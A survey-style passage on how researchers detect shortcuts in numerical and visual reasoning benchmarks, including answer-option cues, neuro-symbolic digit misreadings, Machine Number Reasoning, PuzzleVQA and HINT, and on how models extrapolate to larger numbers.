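In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) exposed this flaw by hiding the grid and training networks on the answer options alone. Guessing would score 12.5 percent. ResNet scored about 72 percent and CoPINet about 94 percent, slightly more than the 91 percent CoPINet scored when given the whole puzzle.

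Their corrected benchmark, I-RAVEN, builds the options by repeated doubling. With the same right answer, the program could proceed as follows:

1. It chooses number as the first attribute to vary and adds a copy with four shapes. There are now two options.
2. It chooses size and adds a copy of each option with large shapes, which makes four.
3. It chooses colour and adds a copy of each option in black, which makes eight.

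Four options now have three shapes and the other four have four shapes. Size and colour are split equally too, so picking the most common values no longer singles out one option. With the grid hidden, CoPINet scored about 14 percent and ResNet about 12 percent, so the options alone were of little or no use. When trained and tested on complete I-RAVEN puzzles, CoPINet scored about 46 percent, half its score on RAVEN.

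Hiding the question shows that a shortcut exists, but a network that sees the whole puzzle might still solve it without the shortcut. CoPINet's drop from 91 to 46 percent is better evidence that it relied on the options. The new options are no harder for a solver that understands the grid, since most of them differ from the right answer in two or three attributes instead of one.

Even CoPINet's 46 percent on I-RAVEN doesn't show that it learned anything about number. In the example above, a solver that works out only the size can rule out four options and score 25 percent by guessing among the rest. One that works out size and colour will score 50 percent while ignoring number. To test number, researchers would have to report accuracy on puzzles in which the remaining options differ only in number.

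CounterCount's options contain a similar cue. Its program offers the usual number, the altered number and two other numbers, one of which is always larger than the first two. The largest option is therefore never right, and ruling it out raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third. If the usual number is 2 and the options are 2, 4, 7 and 8, the altered number must be 7, because the program has put one extra option midway between the usual and altered numbers, rounded down, and the other just above them both.

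The models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested had little opportunity to learn this cue, because they did not train on the benchmark. They scored 46.8 percent on altered pictures without answer options, close to the 49.5 percent they scored with them. A network trained on thousands of such questions could learn the cue, so anyone who uses them for training should also test the network with the picture hidden.

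### Misreading digits without getting the sums wrong

Some systems, called neuro-symbolic, use a neural network to read the digits in a picture and a fixed program to add them. Their standard exercise, MNIST-Addition, uses pictures of two handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. During training, the system receives the correct sum but no labels for the individual digits. Since the program always adds correctly, one might expect a system that gets the sums right to have read the digits correctly.

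Suppose the training pictures show only four different pairs:

1 + 3 = 4

1 + 4 = 5

2 + 3 = 5

2 + 4 = 6

The network could read 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 3, 2 and 3. The program would then calculate 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5, 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Every sum would be right, even though the network had misread every digit.

Algebra gives all the readings that fit. If the network reads 1 as a, it must read 3 as 4 − a to satisfy the first sum and 4 as 5 − a to satisfy the second. To satisfy the third, it must read 2 as a + 1. The fourth sum then holds for any a, because (a + 1) + (5 − a) = 6. Each reading must be a digit from 0 to 9, so a can be any digit from 0 to 4.

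| How the network reads 1, 2, 3, 4 | Training sums | Its answer to 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 5 | all correct | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | all correct | 3 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | all correct | 5 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | all correct | 7 |
| 4, 5, 0, 1 | all correct | 9 |

The new pair 1 + 2 separates these readings because each gives a different answer for it. Additional pictures of the same four pairs cannot separate them, however many there are. Adding 1 + 2 = 3 to the training data removes the ambiguity, since a + (a + 1) = 3 only if a is 1.

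Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a misreading a reasoning shortcut. They define it as a reading that fits the training data as well as any other but differs from the true one. For a network that reads each digit separately, their formula for the number of shortcuts comes down to this:

shortcuts = readings r with r(x) + r(y) = x + y for every training pair (x, y), minus 1

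Subtracting the correct reading leaves four shortcuts in the example. The number of shortcuts depends on the program's rule, the pairs in the training data, what the training rewards, and how the network is built.

Whether the network reads the digits together or separately matters even when the training data include every pair of digits. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system on all 100 pairs and kept 30 systems of each type that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network processed both pictures together, between 82.9 and 100 percent of the systems had learned a shortcut. Such a network can read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, yet read 3 differently in other pairs. When the network had to read each digit separately, none of the systems learned a shortcut.

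Reading the digits separately works here because the training data include pairs such as 7 + 7 = 14. If the network reads both sevens the same way, it must read them as 7 to get 14. The ten pairs of equal digits therefore determine all ten readings. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) accordingly uses the full MNIST-Addition as a benchmark that is provably free of reasoning shortcuts.

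Reading each digit separately did not ensure that networks learned the digits when Marconato and colleagues left most pairs out of training. The training data in MNIST-EvenOdd contain only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both false alarms and misses, the systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but only between 0.1 and 0.3 on the digits. Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so the networks must have been misreading them systematically.

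*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a misreading that networks often learned from a similar set. The training sums for the even digits included 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10 and 2 + 8 = 10. The networks read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, so the three sums became 5 + 1, 9 + 1 and 7 + 3, which have the same results.

### Repairing the ambiguity

Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. They gave the network labels for some of the digits, rewarded it for using all the digits about equally often, or had it redraw each picture from its own reading of the digits. The table gives the digit scores for the three types of system.

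| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal use of digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some digits labelled | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Equal use and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Redrawing alone failed because it prevents only misreadings that merge different digits. In the example with four pairs, it would rule out 2, 3, 2, 3, because the network couldn't tell from that reading whether to draw a 1 or a 3, but it would permit 3, 4, 1, 2, which keeps all the digits distinct. The misreading of even digits as odd ones also keeps the digits distinct, so redrawing permits it too.

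Training on two operations worked much better. Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on the sums of three pairs of digits, their products or both. The digit scores were practically zero with sums alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone, and at least 98.3 with both. A sum and a product together determine two numbers except for their order. For example, 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2, but their product is 3 rather than 4. In the example with four pairs, adding the products of those same pairs would also eliminate all four shortcuts, without any new pictures.

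A network can also misread a digit and still get a product right, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on sums and products of digits and found 94 cases in which misread digits still gave the right result. All 94 were products involving zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every such case involved 7 instead. Most of these cases may be ordinary mistakes that happened not to change the result, since Xu calculated that independent misreadings at the networks' own error rates would produce 6.2 cases per network, compared with the 9.4 observed.

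Researchers can also look for ambiguity before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a program that searches for every reading compatible with the training sums. If it finds more than one, a second program adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. The search is practical for small problems, but deciding in general whether only one reading fits is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

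The outcome of such a check depends on which readings it considers. MNIST-Half, a small version of MNIST-Addition with the digits 0 to 4, has the training sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that gets these sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can misread 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) counts these as two shortcuts. By default, Takemura and colleagues consider only readings that give every digit a different value. MNIST-Half would then pass as free of shortcuts, because both shortcuts give two digits the same value. Their program can also search without the restriction, and they report both results.

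*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a test of the repair on MNIST-Half, in which researchers add 0 + 2 = 2 to the training data, then 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. In principle, 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, because once the network has to read 2 as 2, the original sums determine 3 and 4.

Without new training data, researchers can still find out which digits are uncertain. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the BEARS method, which trains several networks and encourages them to learn different readings. On MNIST-Half, these networks should agree on 0 and 1 but disagree on 2, 3 and 4. Users can tell from the disagreement which digits not to trust, though the method doesn't correct the misreading.

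A system that adds new pairs correctly has probably read the digits correctly, provided that misreading them would give wrong sums for those pairs. In the example, 1 + 2 meets this condition, but another picture of 2 + 3 would not. Whether correct answers indicate correct reading also depends on the task. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a digit-arithmetic task that a network can solve even if it reads every digit from 0 to 9 as a 4.

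A network that reads correctly is still far from grasping number, because the program does all the arithmetic. The test with new pairs is therefore more informative for a network that must also learn addition, such as Hoshen and Peleg's.

The table lists these controls together with those for area and common answers.

| Shortcut | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the usual number | Change the number of parts in a familiar picture | The model may recognize a small number at a glance or adjust the usual one |
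| Comparing the answer options | Hide the question, then balance the options | Size or colour may be enough to find many of the right answers |
| Misreading digits consistently | Test new pairs that separate the possible readings | A fixed program may be doing the arithmetic |
| Judging by area or item size | Hold each cue constant in a separate set of pictures | The network may switch between cues or combine them |
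| Giving the most common answer | Compare the score with that of always giving this answer | A higher score may come from another cue |

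## Whether networks use relations and symmetry between numbers

A model that reads every digit in a puzzle correctly still has to identify which numbers belong together, the order in which they enter the calculation, and the relation that all the panels share. Networks built for such puzzles solve just over half of those in the main benchmark, and the best vision-language models solve nearly all puzzles of some simpler types. These scores are fairly good evidence that models can find relations, but they provide much less evidence about symmetry, which hardly anyone has tested separately.

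### How grouping changes the answer

Take a puzzle whose panels are squares with four parts. The first panel has 5 and 13 in the top row and 7 and 15 in the bottom row. The second has 8 and 2 above 18 and 12. The last has 9 and 14 above 6 and a gap. If the numbers form two pairs with equal sums, the answer depends on the pairs:

| Pairs | Sum of the complete pair | Missing number |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal opposites | 14 + 6 = 20 | 11 |
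| Rows | 9 + 14 = 23 | 17 |
| Columns | 9 + 6 = 15 | 1 |

In both of the first two panels, each diagonal adds up to 20, while the row sums differ, as do the column sums. The answer is therefore 11.

A solver can also get 11 without finding the pairs. The four numbers in each complete panel add up to 40, so a solver could ignore the pairs and choose the number that brings the incomplete panel's total to 40.

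Symmetry becomes more useful as the panels hold more numbers. Eight numbers can form four pairs in 105 ways. If the numbers sit in the eight slices of a circle, only seven of these ways consist entirely of neighbours, entirely of opposite slices or entirely of mirror images. Zhang and colleagues based the groups in Machine Number Sense on the laws of Gestalt psychology, which describe how people see nearby or similar things as belonging together. A solver that groups numbers in the same way can skip most of the 105 pairings.

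Order also matters when the calculation includes subtraction or division. A panel usually doesn't show the calculation's result, so thousands of calculations fit any single panel, and the solver has to compare panels to narrow them down.

### Machine Number Reasoning

Li and colleagues built a benchmark named Machine Number Reasoning to test these abilities, using the same kind of generator as Machine Number Sense. The solver sees three complete panels and chooses which of eight other panels follows the same relation, so guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time. In their example, the three panels are 5 + 56 / 2 / 14, 6 + 77 / 1 / 77 and 3 + 48 / 2 / 6, which all equal 7. The correct option contains 1, 84, 2 and 7, because 1 + 84 / 2 / 7 also equals 7.

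The benchmark has 145 configurations, which come from 29 combinations of layout and grouping, each drawn with five different shapes. Every configuration has 1,000 puzzles. In the standard test, a network trains on 600 puzzles from each configuration and is tested on 200 others.

Li and colleagues also designed a network for the task, DARR, which checks whether one part of a panel follows from the rest. It works as follows:

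1. An image component turns each panel into a grid of features, which the network cuts into four equal patches.
2. The network picks one patch as the target and predicts it from the other three.
3. It repeats the prediction for all six possible orders of those three patches. A component called the Order Gate gives more weight to the orders that work best.
4. It applies the same predictor to the three example panels and to one of the options. If the option follows the same relation, the prediction should work for all four panels.

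The idea can be illustrated with numbers in place of patches. If a + b / c / d = 7, then d must be b / (c × (7 − a)). This gives 56 / (2 × 2) = 14 for the first example panel and 84 / (2 × 6) = 7 for the correct option, and both match the actual values of d. One of the wrong options has 33, 65, 2 and 7, for which the formula gives −1.25 instead of 7, so the solver can reject it.

The real network has no such formula and must learn its predictor from examples. Each of its patches is also a quarter of a picture rather than a single number, so when a panel holds eight numbers, a patch covers about two of them. The six orders of three patches are only a few of the orders in which a calculation could use eight numbers.

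A second branch of DARR compares whole panels. It predicts the option from all three example panels, and also from two at a time in case one panel contains misleading features. The network then combines both branches into a score for each option.

### A reusable rule or a familiar layout

DARR solved 55.0 percent of the puzzles in the standard test. The next best network, PredRNet, which also reasons by prediction but was designed for other visual puzzles, solved 49.0 percent.

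| Accuracy (%) | PredRNet | DARR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, holistic | 54.1 | 56.2 | 2.1 |
| Composition, holistic | 45.5 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| Partition, holistic | 59.8 | 60.1 | 0.3 |
| Combination, analytic | 45.8 | 55.5 | 9.7 |
| Composition, analytic | 47.2 | 56.7 | 9.5 |
| Partition, analytic | 45.9 | 54.4 | 8.5 |
| Mean, familiar configurations | 49.0 | 55.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean, unseen configurations | 48.1 | 53.8 | 5.7 |

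Nearly all of DARR's lead comes from analytic puzzles, where the solver has to divide the numbers into groups, as one would expect if DARR made better use of the relations within a panel. The older networks RelBase and MRNet did much worse on analytic puzzles than on holistic ones. MRNet, for instance, solved 53.7 percent of the holistic partition puzzles and 28.3 percent of the analytic ones. Zhang and colleagues had found similar scores on the two types and took this as a sign that networks ignore grouping, but that pattern doesn't recur here.

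The result on unseen configurations looks like even better evidence. For this test, Li and colleagues trained the networks on 87 configurations, used 29 to adjust them and tested them on the remaining 29. DARR's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which suggests it had learned a rule it could apply to new layouts.

But most of those layouts were probably similar to ones in training. Each layout and grouping occurs with five shapes, so a network can be tested on a hexagon with four parts after training on a square with four parts. If Li and colleagues split the configurations at random, about 98 percent of the test configurations had a counterpart in training that differed only in shape. The split also withholds no operations from training, so it tests networks on new drawings more than on new calculations.

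Other models also had small drops on unseen configurations. PredRNet, which doesn't search through orders, lost 0.9 points, and MRNet lost 0.3. Generalizing to these configurations therefore doesn't depend on DARR's special design.

Li and colleagues also measured what each component contributes. A plain network with the same image component and two simple layers on top scored 48.7 percent. Adding the branch that predicts patches raised this to 52.4 percent without the Order Gate and 53.4 percent with it, so choosing among orders added one percentage point. Because the designers built the search over orders into the network, this gain doesn't show that a network would discover by itself that order matters.

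DARR also needed many examples. Its accuracy was 31.0 percent when it was trained on 8,700 puzzles, a tenth of the training set. People did well on Machine Number Sense without extensive training, although they had to supply a number rather than choose a panel.

### A cue in the size of the numbers

The wrong options can also let a network choose correctly by matching the size of one number, without calculating anything. The program makes most of them by changing the operations in the correct calculation, which can change how large the number in a given place tends to be. In the published example, the first number is 5, 6 and 3 in the three example panels, and 10, 33, 19, 56, 66, 16, 48 and 1 in the eight options. Since the hidden result is 7 and the division yields at least 1, the first number can't be more than 6, and only the right option has a single digit there.

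One example can't show how often this works. Li and colleagues noticed that changing only the operations could leave clear clues in short analytic puzzles, so they changed the numbers in those instead. DARR's larger lead on analytic puzzles than on holistic ones may therefore partly reflect the different wrong options.

They report no test with the example panels hidden, the check that exposed the clues in RAVEN's answer options. That test would be worth running, but it would not detect the cue just described, because a network can use that cue only by comparing the options with the examples. To remove the cue, the program would have to give the wrong options numbers of similar size in each place.

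DARR scored between 99.0 and 99.4 percent on RAVEN and two corrected versions of it, so it can find relations between panels when those relations involve a few shapes and their size, colour or number. Its errors on Machine Number Reasoning could come from misread digits as well as from missed relations, as could those of the networks tested on Machine Number Sense.

### Vision-language models on number patterns

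Vision-language models are not deliberately trained on thousands of puzzles of one kind before such a test. In *PuzzleVQA*, Chia, Toh and colleagues (2024) generated 2,000 puzzles from 20 templates to test how well these models find a pattern in a single picture. Each puzzle combines a layout with a simple rule, and nearly all have four answer options. In one template, a hexagon has six coloured slices, and opposite slices have the same colour. The solver must name the colour of the slice marked with a question mark.

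GPT-4V, the best model in that test, got one of these hexagons wrong. Its output described the colours as alternating around the hexagon and gave green as the answer. But the rule linked opposite slices rather than neighbouring ones, and the slice opposite the gap was blue. GPT-4V solved 67.5 percent of the puzzles about numbers alone and 46.4 percent of all puzzles with a single concept, such as number or colour. On a sample from all the templates, 23 university students averaged 91.6 percent and GPT-4V scored 47.5 percent.

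To find the source of the errors, Chia and colleagues added correct explanations to the question one stage at a time. The first stage described the picture, for example by listing the colours around the hexagon. The second also stated the rule, in this case that opposite slices match. With both, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus solved almost every puzzle, so they could apply the rule but had trouble seeing the picture correctly and finding the rule themselves. LLaVA-13B and Gemini Pro improved most when they were also given the steps for applying the rule.

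*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) compares published scores with new ones and shows that newer models have largely closed the gap on the number puzzles. Guessing yields 25 percent in every column.

| Accuracy (%) | Numbers alone | Numbers and colours | Numbers and shapes | Numbers and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 67.5 | 56.0 | 52.5 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 37.0 |
| o3 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 92.0 | 45.0 |
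| o4-mini | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.0 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.0 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State | 96.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 86.0 |

GPT-5.2 is the exception among the newer models. The o3 and o4-mini scores come from their high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 may have been allowed less reasoning.

The low scores in the last column may come more from difficulty judging size than from difficulty with number. In one of the puzzles, the label on a bar depends on the bar's height, so the solver has to judge which bars are equally tall. Vis2State, the method in the bottom row, lets the model zoom in, measure pixels and colours, list the facts it finds, and run a program on that list. It raised DeepSeek's score on numbers and size by 24.5 points but its score on numbers alone by only 3. Most of the improvement across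 all the PuzzleVQA puzzles came from the measuring tools, which raised the score from 85.2 to 92.1 percent without any programs. The full method reached 93.3 percent.

Jin and colleagues also took 200 PuzzleVQA puzzles that DeepSeek's programs had solved, most of them about numbers, colours or sizes in a grid or other regular layout. For each puzzle, they changed the listed facts so that a different option became correct, then reran the old program. It chose the new correct option in 187 cases. A program that merely contained the old answer would have failed, so nearly all of these programs must have expressed a relation that also held for other values.

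This shows that the model can turn a picture into a general rule, at least for puzzles it has solved. The program then does the calculation, as in the neuro-symbolic systems that add digits, but here the model wrote the program itself. The puzzles are simple, though, and the benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on similar examples.

### Harder puzzles and correct descriptions

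The gap between models and people is larger on more varied puzzles. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles modelled on intelligence tests, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. On the abstract puzzles, people scored 90.3 percent, compared with averages of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 47.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 41.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Few of these puzzles are likely to depend on arithmetic, so the scores reflect the use of relations in general.

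Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave five models 209 puzzles with photographs or realistic images and had them describe each picture before answering. When the description was correct, Claude Opus 5 still got about 9 percent of the puzzles wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol about 12 percent. Seeing the picture correctly is therefore not always enough, although a description judged correct may still omit something the model needed.

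They also gave three older models correct descriptions of the pictures, without revealing the rule. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 28.4 points on sequences but only 4 points on finding the odd one out. GPT-4o, which already described most pictures correctly, gained 2 to 6 points and still missed 10 to 17 percent of the puzzles, depending on the type. Perception can therefore be the main obstacle for weaker models, as Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VISURIDDLES* for abstract visual reasoning in general, but stronger models still have some difficulty with the relations.

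A more recent result is evidence against treating such errors as a fixed limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the score on the standard setup was 70.3 percent.

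Memory probably explains much of the gap between the setups. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 and 62.7 percent in the two setups. Simon Willison explains on his weblog that the adapted setup preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model tracked objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact algebraic notation.

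The failures of GPT-4V and the networks from 2020 therefore don't show a general limit on abstract visual reasoning in neural networks. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test numerical reasoning on its own, because a player can work out how a game responds to its moves without adding two numbers or deciding which numbers form a pair.

### Tests of symmetry

There is little evidence on whether networks use symmetry. PuzzleVQA includes rules about opposite parts, but a high score on a whole category doesn't show whether a model used the symmetry of the layout or tried several relations until one fitted. In the mirror and rotation tests of counting, the correct total stays the same after the picture changes, and a model can pass them without detecting any symmetry.

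Some experiments study symmetry without numbers. *VRIQ* has puzzles about rotated figures, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8 percent with abstract figures and 35.1 percent with real objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with real objects, scoring 80.4 percent, compared with 55.1 percent with abstract figures. The two sets contain different puzzles, so one may be harder for a given model, but neither model handles rotation equally well in all pictures.

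*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a more controlled test of seven image components, including versions of CLIP, which many vision-language models build on. The pictures consist of columns, one of which has mirror-symmetric edges, a cue that helps people tell an object from its background. Probes trained to find objects in natural images were right 52.6 to 56.7 percent of the time, while probes trained on the symmetric pictures were right 66.6 to 81.8 percent of the time. The components' activity contains information about symmetry, but a probe trained on natural images hardly detects it.

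*CLIPSym* (2025) provides similar evidence. It describes a system that uses CLIP's features to mark mirror axes and centres of rotation in images, and that outperformed earlier methods on three datasets. This system was also trained to detect symmetry, so its success shows that the features are useful for detecting symmetry, but not that a vision-language model uses them when it solves a puzzle. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes a task, also without numbers, in which Google's video model Veo has to fill the empty half of a grid to make a coloured pattern symmetrical, without such training.

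As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that changes only the symmetry of the numbers' positions. A puzzle generator could create one by starting with a circle of eight slices, where the numbers in opposite slices form four pairs that share a relation. It would keep the numbers, the pairs and the relation, but move the pairs into one of the 98 irregular pairings of slices. A solver that relies on symmetry should then do worse, while one that tries every possible pairing should do as well as before.

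## Whether skill extends to larger numbers and longer sums

Researchers use extrapolation, which means testing a network on numbers, expressions or layouts outside those seen in training, to tell whether it has learned an operation or memorized examples. A person who has memorized all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 will pass any test within that range but will have no answer for 201 + 760, while a person who can add in columns will be able to do both.

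A test can go beyond the training data in three ways:

- New combinations of known numbers: the training data contain 54 + 22 and 67 + 9, and the test asks for 54 + 9.
- Larger numbers: no number in training exceeds 99, and the test asks for 254 + 122.
- Longer expressions: the training data contain 3 + 4 × 2, and the test asks for 3 + 4 × 2 − 5 + 6 × 1.

The fifth test of a number concept, that operations work on new numbers, requires at least the first kind, which Hoshen and Peleg's addition network achieved. The unseen layouts in Machine Number Reasoning mostly changed the drawings. Counting ranges show how far a model counts exactly, but not whether it has gone beyond its training.

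A network can also fail such a test for reasons unrelated to the operation. The networks tested on Machine Number Sense, for example, had no output symbol for any answer above 99. Too short a limit on answer length can have the same effect. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a logic task on which GPT-4o scored 44 percent when its answers could be at most 256 tokens long, and 100 percent when the limit was 2,048.

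Unfamiliar images can have the same effect. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, trained a convolutional network to count one to five copies of the letters B, C, D or E. It was right on 99.9 percent of new pictures of the same kind, but on only 63.0 percent of pictures with new letters and brightness, which still showed one to five items. A second network, which looked at one small region after another and also received each region's position, scored 97.1 percent on the unfamiliar pictures.

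### Handwritten arithmetic

HINT, a benchmark of handwritten arithmetic, tests larger numbers and longer expressions separately. Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics*, built expressions such as (3 + 2) × 8 from images of handwritten symbols, using only single-digit numbers. Subtractions that would go below zero give 0, and divisions round up, so 2 ÷ (5 × 4) equals 1. In training, the network receives only the picture and the final answer.

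The 998,000 training expressions have at most ten operators, and no intermediate or final value exceeds 100. No single answer accounts for more than 5 percent of the expressions, so a model gains little by always giving the most common answer. The test expressions, all in new handwriting, have up to 20 operators and values up to 10,000.

The best network that Li, Huang and colleagues trained was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They also tested GPT-3, a language model not trained on HINT, on 100 typed expressions from each set. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) describes a later system, NSR, which recognizes the symbols with a neural network, determines how they fit together and learns a small program for each symbol's meaning.

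| Accuracy (%) | Transformer, images | Transformer, typed symbols | GPT-3, direct answer | GPT-3, step by step | NSR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training expressions in new handwriting | 88.4 | 98.0 | 19 | 42 | 88.5 |
| New expressions within the training limits | 86.0 | 96.8 | 9 | 36 | 86.2 |
| More operators | 62.5 | 78.2 | 3 | 5 | 67.1 |
| Larger values | 10.9 | 11.7 | 10 | 49 | 83.2 |
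| More operators and larger values | 19.0 | 22.4 | 2 | 6 | 58.2 |
| Mean | 53.1 | 61.5 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 76.0 |

The transformer handled new combinations almost as well as old ones, did worse on longer expressions, and mostly failed on larger values. Typed symbols raised the score on larger values by less than one point, so misread handwriting doesn't explain that failure.

Li, Huang and colleagues report that all the trained networks had nearly zero accuracy when the answer was above 100. Yet the transformer got some of the larger-value expressions right. About 29 percent of all test answers are above 100, so roughly 5,100 of the 18,640 expressions in the last two sets must have a large intermediate value but a final answer of at most 100. If the transformer got none of the answers above 100 right, it solved a little over half of these 5,100. Some of them can be solved without calculating the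 large value. In 5 − 9 × 9 × 2, for instance, noticing that the product is more than 5 is enough, since the answer is then 0.

The failure may therefore lie partly in writing the answer. The transformer produces answers digit by digit, so it has the symbols for 162, but the only three-digit answer that could have appeared in its training data was 100. HINT can't show whether the network is unable to calculate products above 100 or has never learned to write longer answers.

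Writing out the steps raised GPT-3's score on larger values from 10 to 49 percent. This isn't strictly extrapolation, because its training texts probably included larger numbers. NSR's score of 83.2 percent is better evidence of an operation that extends beyond its training range. A multiplication program works the same way for 9 × 9 and 90 × 90, but a network without one has to learn this regularity from examples.

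Li, Huang and colleagues also extrapolated from their scores to larger transformers. They estimated that, with the same kind of training, a transformer would need 10³³ parameters to reach 90 percent accuracy on the hardest set, which they call impractical. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published HINT results newer than NSR's, so the scores come from networks from around 2021 and don't show what current vision-language models can do.

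### Matrix puzzles with longer rows

*I-RAVEN-X*, a 2025 benchmark by Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, lengthens the rows of I-RAVEN's matrix puzzles from three panels to ten, so an arithmetic relation links more values. It also raises the maximum value from 10 to 1,000. The models receive each panel as a list of numbers in text, so the puzzles test relations without requiring vision.

On the arithmetic relations, the average accuracy of two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, fell from roughly 60 percent on the original puzzles to below 10 percent on the extended ones. The accuracy of reasoning models fell from roughly 80 percent to a little over 60 percent. This contrast suggests that much of the language models' drop came from writing out too few steps before answering, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

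The same researchers also made the values uncertain by giving probabilities instead of exact numbers and adding irrelevant attributes. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.6 percent of the original puzzles but 17.0 percent of these, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. This larger drop is mostly evidence about reasoning with uncertain information rather than with larger numbers.

### A missing rule or unreliable execution

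If a network's accuracy drops on larger numbers or longer sums, it may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned the rule but apply it unreliably. The drop alone doesn't show which, because people who know how to add also become less accurate on such problems. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* explains that people's response times and error rates rise with the size of the numbers, and *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* reports that people also make more mistakes when they have to hold other information in memory.

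The pattern of errors is more informative, because a network that lacks a rule should make the same mistake whenever the rule applies, while one that has the rule but applies it unreliably should make scattered mistakes.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, gives a clear case of a network without a general rule for addition. He trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99, written like 49+07=056. These sums include every combination of two digits and a carry, so they supply all the facts needed for longer sums. One network got 92.0 percent of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, it got fewer than one in a thousand right. The numbers hadn't changed, so this failure came from the layout.

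Networks that had also trained on the longer layout still failed on sums such as 241 + 320. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 only when the tens column carries. A network can fit every example by treating that digit as a carry marker, but it will then never write the 5 in 561. Shintani found that his networks favoured the carry marker over the true digit. Extra examples aimed at this confusion reversed the preference, while the same amount of other training data did not. With further targeted training, networks got between 54 and 70 percent of three-digit sums right, depending on the type of sum.

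Large language models may have a similar gap, according to Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*. They tested 12 models and found that accuracy sometimes fell for numbers of four to six digits and then rose again for eight to ten, which would be odd if the models used the same procedure at every length. When they replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81 to 7.51 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that its skill depended on familiar digits, although keeping track of ten new symbols also adds work unrelated to addition.

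Yan, Lu and colleagues' third finding, that models often solve A + B but fail on B + A, is weaker. They sampled ten answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B. For 3,961 of 50,000 pairs, the model solved one order but failed the other in at least five of the ten tries. It did so in all ten tries for only 151 pairs. Most of these failures were therefore inconsistent, as one would expect from slips.

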